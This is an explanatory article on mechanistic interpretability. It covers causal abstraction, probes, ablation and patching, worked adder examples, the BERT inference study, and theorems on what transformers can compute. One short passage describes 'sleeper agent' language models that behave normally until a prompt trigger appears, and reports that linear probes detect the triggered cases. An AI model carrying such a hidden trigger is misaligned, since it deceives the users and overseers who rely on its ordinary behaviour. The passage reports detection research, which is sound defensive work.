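# Testing causal abstractions in neural networks: mechanistic hypotheses and general theorems about transformers

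## Neural networks as systems open to experiment

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computation inside trained neural networks produces their outputs. Much of the field proposes simple algorithms and asks whether a particular network carries them out. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the algorithm's variables and matching changes to the network's internal state have matching effects. Researchers mostly test such claims by experiment. There are also theorems about a different question, which is what whole families of networks can and cannot compute.

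### Layers, weights and training

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and transforms it in stages called layers. The numbers a layer produces on a given input are its activations. A typical unit in a layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The activations change from one input to the next, but the weights stay the same.

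Neural networks learn their weights through a procedure called gradient descent. Training starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures the error, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it, repeating these steps a very large number of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the error is large when the model assigned a low probability to whatever came next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The trained weights carry out some procedure for the task, but nobody has a description of that procedure.

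### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, "camembert" might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". Each token has a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector, with some information about position, is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's place in the text. Every later component takes its input from this stream and adds its output back in.

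There are two main types of component:

- **Attention heads** move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the match scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. A layer runs many heads in parallel and sums their outputs.
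- **Feed-forward layers**, also known as MLPs, work on each position separately. They stretch the vector out to a greater length, apply a nonlinear function, and compress it again.

Apart from a rescaling step, a standard layer takes the residual stream h and computes h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). The stream at any depth is therefore the starting vectors plus everything that heads and feed-forward layers have added so far, so an experimenter can remove one head's contribution and leave the others in place. After the last layer, a linear step turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores at the last position give the probabilities for the next token.

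These models are large. Gaperon, studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A ten-token prompt produces about 1.3 million residual-stream activations, counting the stream once per layer and excluding activations inside the attention heads and feed-forward layers.

### A network as a causal model

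Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. A variable Y is a parent of X if changing Y while everything else stays fixed can change the value of X.

A neural network fits this definition directly. Every activation is a variable, and its mechanism is the arithmetic that computes it from earlier activations. A single run of a transformer has no loops, so the input determines every other activation. A chatbot can still answer the same question differently on two occasions, because the surrounding program draws each token at random from probabilities that the model computes deterministically. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and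 colleagues, 2026) applies the more general structural causal model, which adds outside variables with a probability distribution, to a range of complex systems. For a network, the choice of input can serve as the outside variable.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Formally, it replaces that variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In practice, the experimenter pauses the run after some step, writes in new numbers and continues. The experimenter also makes an important choice about what counts as a variable, which can be a single activation, a head's whole output or a direction in the residual stream.

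### Reading, removing and replacing

Probing observes a network's activations without changing them. The researcher trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict a property of the input from the activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. High accuracy suggests that the activations contain the information, though a flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much worse it does.

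Ablation removes. The researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much the network's performance drops.

Patching replaces an activation with the value that the same component had on a different input. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, the researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" but replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that helps determine which city the model names. Patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Researchers use the terms loosely. Barez and colleagues, for example, also count setting an activation to zero as patching.

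A network small enough to check by hand shows how much the results of these methods can differ. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes this network, which adds three whole numbers x, y and z, each between 0 and 9. It has three hidden units, labelled A, B and C here, and its output is their weighted sum.

| Unit | Computes | Value on (1, 2, 3) | Output weight |
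|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | 3 | 0 |
| B | x + y + z | 6 | 1 |
| C | z | 3 | 0 |

A probe on A recovers x + y perfectly because A equals x + y. But on the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6, and it still outputs 6 when we set A to 0 or to 9, its value on the input (4, 5, 6). The output weight on A is zero, so changing A cannot affect the output. In causal-model terms, A is not a parent of the output.

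Unit B behaves differently. Setting it to zero makes the output 0, and setting it to its average over all inputs makes the output 13.5. Both ablations show that B matters but not what information it carries. Patching in B's value from another input, (4, 5, 6), is much more informative because it makes the output 15, the correct sum for that input.

Now change the output weights to 1, 0 and 1. The network still adds correctly. Its hidden units have exactly the same activations as before on every input, so every probe gives the same result as before. But the output is now A + C, and writing 9 into A on the input (1, 2, 3) produces 12. The two versions agree in their behaviour and in everything a probe can find, and they get to the sum by different steps. An intervention tells them apart at once. (So does a glance at the output weights, but that is a luxury of having three of them.)

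Something similar happens in trained language models. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), names the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the two directly when a model judges factual statements truthfully or deceptively. It splits the model's activations into many features and ranks them by how heavily a probe relies on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Ablating the features they shared flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating the same number of probe-only or random features.

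Probes can still be useful for detection, where it may not matter whether the model uses the information they find. Barez and colleagues cite work on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Simple linear probes identified the triggered cases with a score above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%.

Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. If a component is never zero in ordinary runs, setting it to zero may do damage partly because the value is unusual. Networks also often spread information over many units, and Millière and Buckner note that researchers can switch off many attention heads in trained models with little visible effect. A second route through the network may have preserved the behaviour, so the lack of damage does not show that the component was unused. In the adder, the zero weight is enough to settle whether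 the component is used, but large transformers rarely provide such clear evidence.

### Theorems about all transformers, hypotheses about one

Statements about transformers in general are easy to confuse with statements about a particular trained model. One general fact is that, in models that generate text from left to right, the prediction made at position j cannot depend on any later token, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also notes. This is because a head at position j can draw only on position j and earlier ones. The starting vector at position j depends on token j alone. Each head adds something that depends only on positions up to j, and each feed-forward layer adds something that depends only on position j, so no layer can make the vector at position j depend on a later token.

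That is a general theorem, though a very modest one, because it is a proved statement about a whole class of networks. It holds for every transformer of this type whatever its weights, including an untrained one that outputs gibberish. Such work is older than transformers. In 1969 Minsky and Papert studied which functions particular neural architectures could represent, and their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research.

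A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which internal steps a particular trained network uses to produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example from a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C, because C followed B last time. On the proposed account, a head in the first layer writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer uses that information to attend to C and raises C's probability. The two heads form a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly produces the behaviour. Ablating heads of the second type damages the model's ability to learn from its context, which is evidence for the account.

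A theorem about the architecture could show that weights implementing this procedure exist, but not that training produced them. The experiments on this model also leave open whether a differently trained transformer does the same thing.

Mechanistic hypotheses can in principle be proved, since all the weights can be inspected. For the adder, one line of algebra shows that the output equals B on all 1,000 possible inputs. For a language model with millions of activations per prompt, researchers cannot realistically establish most claims of interest by algebra or by checking every input, so they intervene on a sample of inputs and generalise from the results.

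### Full access and the microprocessor

Few sciences have experimental conditions as good as those for studying neural networks. Geiger and colleagues (2021) call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", without the usual problem in causal research of unobserved causes. In later work, they write that researchers can measure and change every small part of a network with perfect precision, which they cannot do with weather, brains or economies. For example, researchers can routinely rerun a network on the same input with one unit altered, but a neuroscientist cannot repeat an experiment on a brain this way.

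Neural networks are still hard to explain, even though their weights and arithmetic fully account for every output. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes this as something of a paradox, because anyone can step through the operations one by one, but doing so does not answer the questions people actually have, such as whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. The search for higher-level explanations has its own problems. Méloux and colleagues describe the field's record as sobering, with many false positives and unstable explanations.

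The best-known warning comes from outside AI. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had reconstructed all 3,510 of its transistors from microscope photographs, accurately enough for a simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated these three games as the chip's "behaviours". They knew every connection and could record every transistor's state, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They also knew what the right answer looked like, because engineers understand the chip at every level, from transistors through logic gates and adders to registers and the instruction cycle.

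The methods found plenty of structure and very little of that answer:

- **Lesions.** Removing single transistors, one at a time, had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Some transistors were necessary for one game only, which invites talk of a "Donkey Kong transistor". This is a mistake, since the transistors implement simple functions such as adding and have no special connection with any game.
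- **Tuning curves.** The activity of a few transistors tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting it.
- **Estimated causal links.** A statistical method that infers influence from the timing of activity got some links right, such as registers affecting the accumulator (the register that holds intermediate results). In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
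- **Summary signals.** Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six components turned up the chip's clock and its read-write signal. Both are real and important parts of the chip, and finding them gave little insight into how it processes information.

They concluded that the results "stayed well short" of a satisfying understanding. The first two findings apply fairly directly to neural networks. The lesions are ablations, and the tuning curves share a weakness with probes, since both pick up correlations that have no causal role.

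It is less clear how much further the lesson goes, because a microprocessor is not a neural network and the simulations covered only the start-up phase of three games. Jonas and Kording themselves suggest that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating a single operation. None of their analyses copied a state from one run into another, or began with a proposed algorithm and checked its predictions, so the study is mainly evidence against collecting data and waiting for a mechanism to emerge. They were more hopeful about testing a stated hypothesis, which they wrote would be reasonably easy given a way to hypothesise the right structure. The difficulty they saw for the brain was the enormous number of candidate models.

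## What a causal abstraction claims about a network

A causal abstraction has to specify which activations an experimenter should change and what should happen afterwards. "The network adds x and y first" sounds like the kind of stated hypothesis that Jonas and Kording had in mind, but it specifies neither.

### Two hypotheses about an adder

Take a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z. It has two hidden units, h1 = x + y and h2 = z, and its output is h1 + h2. (This is the second version of the earlier adder without its idle unit.) Suppose an experimenter can see that the sums are right but does not know how the network reaches them. Here are two candidate algorithms, each with a proposed place for its intermediate results:

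- **Hypothesis A:** add x and y, then add z. Unit h1 carries x + y and h2 carries z.
- **Hypothesis B:** add y and z, then add x. Unit h1 carries y + z and h2 carries x.

Both give the correct sum on every input, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. An interchange intervention can. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, replaces some of its internal values with those it computes on a source input, and makes the matching replacement in the algorithm.

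Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (10, 20, 30). The value of h1 is 30 on the source. Writing 30 into h1 during the base run makes the network output 30 + 3 = 33. Hypothesis A predicts this, because it takes x + y from the source and z from the base. Hypothesis B takes y + z = 50 from the source and x = 1 from the base, so it incorrectly predicts 51.

A different source could have failed to distinguish A from B. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the network outputs 12, A predicts 9 + 3 = 12, and B predicts 11 + 1 = 12. In general, the swap produces x′ + y′ + z, where the primes mark source values, and B predicts x + y′ + z′. The two agree whenever x − z is the same in both inputs, and here it is −2 in both. Geiger and colleagues used this pair of inputs in 2021 to illustrate the method, and it is fine for that purpose, though it can't test A against B.

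The source (10, 20, 30) can also miss a mistake, because x + y equals z in both it and the base. Someone who wrongly thought that h1 held z and h2 held x + y would also predict 33. With the source (4, 5, 6), they would predict 3 + 6 = 9 instead of the correct 12. No single pair is enough, but if x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, which a computer can run through quickly.

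### The definition

Call the network L, for low-level model, and the algorithm H, for high-level model. The claim that H is a causal abstraction of L has four parts:

1. **The high-level model**, written as variables and rules. Hypothesis A has the inputs X, Y and Z, the intermediate variables S = X + Y and W = Z, and the output S + W.
2. **A map τ (tau) from states of the network to states of H.** For A, it reads S off h1 and W off h2.
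3. **A map ω (omega) from interventions on the network to interventions on H.** "Set h1 to 30" becomes "set S to 30".
4. **A requirement that ties them together.** For every intervention i that ω covers, τ(L[i]) = H[ω(i)]. Here L[i] means the values of all the network's variables once i is in force, and H[ω(i)] means the same for the algorithm.

The equation compares two ways to work out the effect of an intervention. On the base input (1, 2, 3), an experimenter can set h1 to 30, let the network finish and translate the result. Or the experimenter can translate the intervention first, set S to 30 and let the algorithm finish. Both give S = 30, W = 3 and an output of 33. If the two results ever differ, H is not an abstraction of L under those maps.

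The map ω need not cover every setting of the network's hidden states. Setting h1 to 3.7 has no counterpart in an algorithm whose variables are whole numbers, and neither do most of the states an experimenter could write into a trained network. *Causal Abstraction* therefore translates only hidden states that some input actually produces. The experimenter runs the network and the algorithm on the same input and pairs up their values.

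If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the high-level variable, no map from activations to values exists and the claim is false. Hypothesis B fails this way, and showing it doesn't require swapping any activations. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4) both set h1 to 3, but y + z is 5 for the first and 6 for the second. This check is less useful in a large network, where two different inputs will rarely produce exactly the same values across thousands of activations.

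### From gases and voters to networks

The definition comes from the more general problem of deciding when two causal models at different levels of detail describe the same system. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) give the example of a gas in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. One model tracks every molecule, another has only temperature and pressure, and both should agree on what heating the gas does. They call the relation between two models that agree in this way an exact transformation. Their models are probabilistic, so intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same probability distribution as translating the intervention and applying it to the simpler model.

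ω must also meet two conditions. First, every high-level intervention needs at least one low-level counterpart, so that the high-level model never describes a change that can't be made in the low-level one. Second, if one low-level intervention is part of another, as removing one light bulb is part of removing two, the same must be true of their high-level translations.

Their example of a failure is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. It is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so "raise total cholesterol" has no single effect for a model to describe. Studies therefore contradicted each other. Total cholesterol was well defined and easy to measure, but it grouped together states that behave differently under intervention.

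Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that exact transformation is far too permissive. A convenient choice of probability distribution can hide real differences between two models. So can a convenient choice of ω, because Rubenstein and colleagues allowed it to be chosen separately from τ. Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in steps:

- They required agreement in deterministic models, where no distribution can cover up a mismatch.
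- They made ω follow from τ. To translate "set h1 to 30", list every network state with h1 = 30 and translate each one. If the results are exactly the states of H with S = 30, the intervention becomes "set S to 30".
- They required the high-level model to be right about all of its possible interventions, where the weaker versions let the modeller choose a subset. They called this strong abstraction.
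- They required each high-level variable to have its own separate group of low-level variables, which gives constructive abstraction.

One example has 99 voters in three groups of 33 and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each group's total vote and who won. It correctly predicts the effect of running an advertisement, but "make voter 3 vote yes" has no clear meaning in it. The high-level model counts as an exact transformation because the example doesn't allow interventions on single voters. Whether a claim about a network is true also depends on which interventions it covers, and it is easy to leave those unstated.

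### Constructive abstraction and the alignment map

Researchers adopted the constructive version of causal abstraction for neural networks. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion of causal abstraction and describes it as particularly useful for AI models. Beckers and Halpern expected it to be the most useful version in practice, and conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive under a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) has since given examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

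The alignment map connects a constructive claim to the network. It divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group that has no high-level counterpart. For each of the other groups, it also gives a function from the group's activations to a value of the corresponding high-level variable. In the three-unit adder described earlier, the idle unit would go in the leftover group. The alignment map determines τ, and τ determines ω, so H and the alignment map together specify the whole hypothesis.

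Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment amounts to three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The high-level model can therefore be much simpler than the network. For example, a network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer can have an abstraction with only a few arrows.

Merging values is the easiest step to get wrong, and one of Geiger and colleagues' own examples shows how. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers, p and q. Its three hidden units compute p − q, q − p and p + q, with negative results replaced by zero, and the output is half their sum. Geiger and colleagues drop the last unit, so that the output depends on p and q directly, and merge the other two into a single yes-or-no variable, "p is at least as large as q". The algorithm then outputs p if yes and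 q if no.

An interchange intervention refutes their claim that this yes-or-no algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, although the algorithm sounds natural and describes the network's behaviour perfectly. With base (1, 5) and source (4, 2), the merged units hold 2 and 0 on the source. This translates to "yes", so the algorithm predicts the base's p, which is 1, but the network outputs (2 + 0 + 6)/2 = 4. The units encode how much larger p is as well as whether it is larger, and the output depends on the amount. If the variable is instead the size of the difference, d, and the output is (d + p + q)/2, the algorithm predicts 4 and passes this test.

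### Approximate abstraction

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and almost no claim about a trained language model would meet that standard. Researchers therefore measure how much the results of the two routes differ. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction using a measure of how similar two high-level states are, a probability distribution that determines which interventions to try and how often, and a statistic, such as the average, that turns the results into one number. Researchers then have to choose a cutoff for accepting the claim.

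All of these choices matter. Suppose the adder's inputs are digits from 0 to 9, and an experimenter swaps h1 between all ordered pairs of inputs. Hypothesis A is exactly right every time. Hypothesis B looks different depending on the measure:

| Measure | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of swaps with the right output | 100% | 6.7% |
| Average error in the output | 0 | 4.6 |
| Largest error in the output | 0 | 18 |

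Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the most common score in this field, is the share of outputs that are right. B is right on only one swap in fifteen, yet its average error of 4.6 might look tolerable for sums that run up to 27. The distribution of test inputs matters even more than the choice of score. If every test input has x = z, then x − z is always zero and B scores 100%.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the largest distance, which does not depend on how often each intervention comes up. They also prove that when the map is constructive and the two models meet a consistency condition, an approximate abstraction H of the low-level model is an exact abstraction of a second, similar low-level model. An algorithm can find that second model in time polynomial in the number of interventions and outside settings. Those numbers are enormous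 for a language model, so the result is more useful for understanding approximate abstraction than for running experiments.

### The same sum, spread over two units

Suppose training had produced a different adder, with h1 = (x + y) + z, h2 = (x + y) − z, and h1 as the output. On the base (1, 2, 3), h1 is 6 and h2 is 0. On the source (10, 20, 30), h1 is 60 and h2 is 0. Replacing the base's h1 with the source's makes the network output 60, but hypothesis A predicted 33.

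That refutes A as stated, because A placed x + y in h1. But x + y is still available in the two units together, since h1 + h2 = 2(x + y) and h1 − h2 = 2z. An experimenter can replace the first of these combinations and hold the other fixed:

- On the base, h1 + h2 = 6 and h1 − h2 = 6.
- On the source, h1 + h2 = 60.
- After the swap, h1 + h2 = 60 and h1 − h2 = 6, so h1 = 33 and h2 = 27.

The output is 33, as an algorithm that adds x and y first would predict.

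| Adder | Source | What the experimenter swaps | A's algorithm predicts | B's algorithm predicts | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 20, 30) | h1 | 33 | 51 | 33 |
| Original | (4, 5, 6) | h1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mixed | (10, 20, 30) | h1 | 33 | 51 | 60 |
| Mixed | (10, 20, 30) | direction h1 + h2 | 33 | 51 | 33 |

The last two rows use the same network, inputs and algorithms, and differ only in the alignment map. The claim "the network adds x and y first" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies where in the network x + y is. If an experimenter swaps h1 and gets 60, the result refutes only one alignment, which is not enough to conclude that the network does not use x + y.

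One could reasonably object that the mixed network's output is just h1, which already holds the complete sum, and that h2 affects nothing. A third hypothesis, that h1 carries x + y + z, correctly predicts the 60 and is also an exact abstraction of the same network. The two claims do not conflict, because they use different alignment maps and make predictions about different interventions, but the definition alone does not give a single answer to "what does this network compute first?"

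Grouping whole units cannot capture the mixed adder, because h1 and h2 each contribute to both quantities. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such cases, which they consider typical of neural networks. The experimenter rewrites the activations in new coordinates using a reversible map, then groups those coordinates as before. Swapping values in the new coordinates and mapping the result back to activations is called a distributed interchange intervention. Their example is a small network that outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1. Its hidden units store the bits along axes rotated by 20 degrees, so neither unit matches either bit, but rotating the axes back recovers both.

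New coordinates must behave like separate parts. Setting two of them must give the same result in either order, and setting one twice must leave only the second value. The directions h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 meet both conditions, since an experimenter can set either without changing the other. In a trained network, nobody knows the right directions beforehand, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them by gradient descent.

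### Matching outputs and decodable information

The claim that an algorithm and a network give the same outputs is easily mistaken for the stronger claim that their intermediate steps also correspond. Geiger and colleagues count matching outputs as a causal abstraction too, because choosing an input is itself an intervention. But this abstraction has only two variables, an input that causes an output, and leaves out everything in between. A swap whose base and source are the same input changes nothing, so it tests only whether the outputs match.

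LIME, a popular explanation method, works at this level. It fits a readable model to a network's outputs on inputs close to a chosen one. Two networks with identical behaviour and different internals get the same explanation, which LIME's developers presented as an advantage. The readable model may have internal structure, as a decision tree does, but the method does not connect that structure to steps in the network. The Stanford AI Lab post reports that networks can have perfect behavioural accuracy and still fail interchange interventions, in which case they solve the task without following the proposed algorithm.

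The other weaker claim is that a probe can read a variable off the activations. A successful probe gives part of τ but no information about ω. If z always equals x + y in a dataset, as it does in (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), a probe on the original adder's h1 recovers z without error, even though the network gets z from h2. As we saw, swapping h1 between those two inputs does not expose the mistake either. Exposing it requires an input that breaks the pattern, such as (4, 5, 6).

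### The BERT study

Geiger and colleagues ran the first large test of a causal abstraction in 2021, on a 12-layer transformer called BERT. An early version of the method had appeared a year before. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

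The sentences came from a dataset of templates that put quantifiers, negations, adjectives and adverbs in fixed positions. The labels came from a tree-shaped algorithm that works out how each pair of matching phrases is related and combines the answers step by step. This algorithm gave the study a hypothesis about how a network might solve the task. On the hardest version, BERT reached 88.5% accuracy after further training on 500,000 examples. A BiLSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word, reached 46.3%. The question was whether BERT had learned something like the tree-shaped algorithm.

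Geiger and colleagues tested the tree one variable at a time. Each high-level model kept a single intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases (for example, "odd idea" and "idea"), and computed the final answer from that variable and the remaining words. This left open how BERT handled everything else. For each variable, they searched for a layer and token position whose activations might represent it. They searched 11 layers for each of the 14 variables, and each of the 154 combinations took a little over an hour.

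At every location they did the following:

1. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs of base and source.
2. For each pair, they replaced the base's activations at that location with the source's, made the matching change in the algorithm, and checked whether the two gave the same answer.
3. They looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap between any two members succeeded, in both directions. At least one swap in the set had to be one for which the algorithm predicted a changed answer.

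On such a set the abstraction holds without exceptions, which is why they preferred its size to a plain success rate.

BERT's best result was for the object noun phrases. At layer 4, above the first sentence's object adjective, its largest set contained 383 of the 1,000 examples (38.3%), compared with at most 0.7% for the BiLSTM on the same variable. For the other variables reported, BERT's sets ranged from 5.5% to 21.4%, while the BiLSTM's never exceeded 2.5%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT partially realises the tree.

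They also tried 22 nearby alternatives, in which the intermediate variable depended on one more word, or on one or two fewer. All did worse, most of them much worse. But adding the first sentence's subject noun gave 37.2%, only 11 examples behind, so the evidence for that exact variable over its closest alternative is weak.

For comparison, probes trained at the same locations detected the noun-phrase relation at almost all of them, but the swaps showed that it affected the answer at only a few.

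The 38.3% is the best score over many locations, on a set of examples selected because the swaps worked on it, and a single predicted change was enough for a set to qualify. These conditions favour a high score, but the BiLSTM had the same advantages and almost no success, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of the search. The study does not show how BERT got the right answer on the other 617 examples, or how to tell in advance which group a new sentence belongs to.

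## General theorems about transformers and what they leave undecided

The BERT experiments tested one network on samples of 1,000 examples, whereas general theorems cover every input of every length. Most of these theorems concern small tasks on strings of bits. Two that appear very often are majority (deciding whether more than half of the bits are 1) and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd). A person would do both by counting, but transformers learn majority fairly easily and usually fail to learn parity.

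### Some weights, no weights or trained weights

A theorem about whether transformers can do a task usually makes one of these claims:

- **Some weights solve it.** The proof is normally a construction, which means that someone writes the weights down.
- **No weights solve it.** The proof has to cover every possible setting of the weights at once.
- **Training finds weights that solve it.** The proof has to deal with gradient descent, or with a simplified stand-in for it.

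Most of the theorems are about expressivity, meaning what a transformer can compute with some choice of weights. Whether training reaches those weights is a separate question, called learnability.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) describes a transformer that computes majority with only one layer and one attention head. The head attends equally to every position, so it outputs the fraction of bits that are 1. The network then subtracts one half, along with a small correction that settles ties, and answers yes if the result is positive. For the input 10110, the fraction is 0.6, so the answer is yes.

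Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that no one-layer transformer computes parity, which had been an open problem. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flipping would change the answer, averaged over all strings. On 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101, because flipping any bit changes the answer, while majority has one of about 8, because a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied. In a one-layer transformer, each number that a head outputs is a ratio of two weighted sums of the bits. From this, they show that the transformer's average sensitivity on n bits grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. Parity's grows as n, so every one-layer transformer fails to compute it once the strings are long enough.

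The theorems are about a single network that has to work at every length. This condition matters because a large enough network can store the answer to every string of one fixed length. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) makes a similar point about copying strings.

Two-layer transformers can compute parity, but the known two-layer constructions rely on features that are unusual in practice, such as position information that depends on the total input length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that avoids these features. So weights that compute parity exist, but training still doesn't produce them.

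In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has many strings of low sensitivity, once inputs are long enough. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it have measure zero, and a random draw has zero probability of producing them. The same argument applies to the function that returns the first bit, since every string has exactly one bit whose flip changes the output. It does not apply to majority, because on most strings no single flip changes the result. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn majority, but they only conjecture that the weights that compute it have positive measure.

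They call parity provably unlearnable, but the theorem concerns the weights before training, which gradient descent then changes. The evidence that the problem persists after training comes from experiments, in which trained transformers kept the same bias towards low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, had already found a reason why gradient descent might struggle with parity. As the training strings get longer, the error changes more and more steeply around solutions for parity, but not around solutions for majority.

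### Circuits and two kinds of attention

Many impossibility results come from the older theory of Boolean circuits. AC0 is the class of tasks that can be done by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers, a polynomial number of gates, and any number of inputs per gate. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Majority and parity are in TC0 but not in AC0. Transformers resemble these circuits because they also have a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions at once.

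Which class applies depends on how the theorist models attention. Real transformers use soft attention, the weighted average over positions described earlier. Hard attention is a simplification in which a head attends only to the position with the highest score, so it can't take an average. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) proves that transformers with hard attention stay within AC0, so none of them can compute majority at every length. If tied positions share the attention equally, transformers can go beyond AC0. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) reports that transformers with soft attention stay within TC0, provided that the number of bits per activation grows only as log n.

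"No transformer can compute majority" is therefore a theorem for hard attention but false for soft attention. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) is unusually complete because it identifies exactly which tasks are possible for these transformers. These tasks are the star-free languages, roughly those that depend on the order of symbols but not on counting in cycles. One stated limitation is that the result does not apply to soft attention.

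Smaller details can matter just as much, such as the tiny constant that prevents division by zero in a real transformer's rescaling step. Kövér and colleagues prove that if this constant is above zero, a transformer can't separate yes from no by a fixed margin at every input length on any task where the answer varies, including majority. They set the constant to zero for their more interesting results.

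### Programs that transformers can run

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation applies a function at each position separately, like a feed-forward layer. A select operation marks which positions each position should look at, and an aggregate operation averages the values there. Together they act like an attention head. Majority takes three lines:

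```
is_one   = (tokens == 1)
fraction = aggregate(select_all, is_one)
answer   = (fraction > 0.5)
```

The program for parity is nearly as short. It multiplies the fraction of 1s by the length to get the number of 1s, then checks whether that number is odd. RASP allows any elementwise function, so this program is valid. The last step is difficult for a feed-forward layer of fixed size because its output can switch between yes and no only a limited number of times as the count increases, and parity needs a switch at every count.

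C-RASP, from *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), is much stricter. Its programs can move information between positions only by counting. The count C(i) = #[j ≤ i : B(j)] is the number of positions up to i at which condition B holds. A program can add, subtract and compare counts. To compute majority, it counts the 1s and the 0s and compares the totals. No C-RASP program computes parity. Every C-RASP program can be turned into a soft-attention transformer, because a head that attends equally to all positions up to i gives the fraction at which B holds. Writing a C-RASP program for a task therefore proves that suitable weights exist.

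Whether a task has a C-RASP program is also a good predictor of whether transformers trained on it can handle inputs longer than any in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) trained networks on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. The existence of a C-RASP program predicted success much better than the task's circuit class did. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same pattern with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500.

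A theorem supports this pattern, but it concerns an idealised learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the guarantee as a limit in which the learner's transformers settle on one underlying algorithm as the training lengths grow. Nobody has proved that gradient descent behaves like this. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) expresses doubt that a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn, and predicts that large networks with random weights will mix many computations chaotically, at least at first.

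### Why the mechanism stays open

These theorems are about which functions a network can compute or learn, and they rarely settle which steps it uses.

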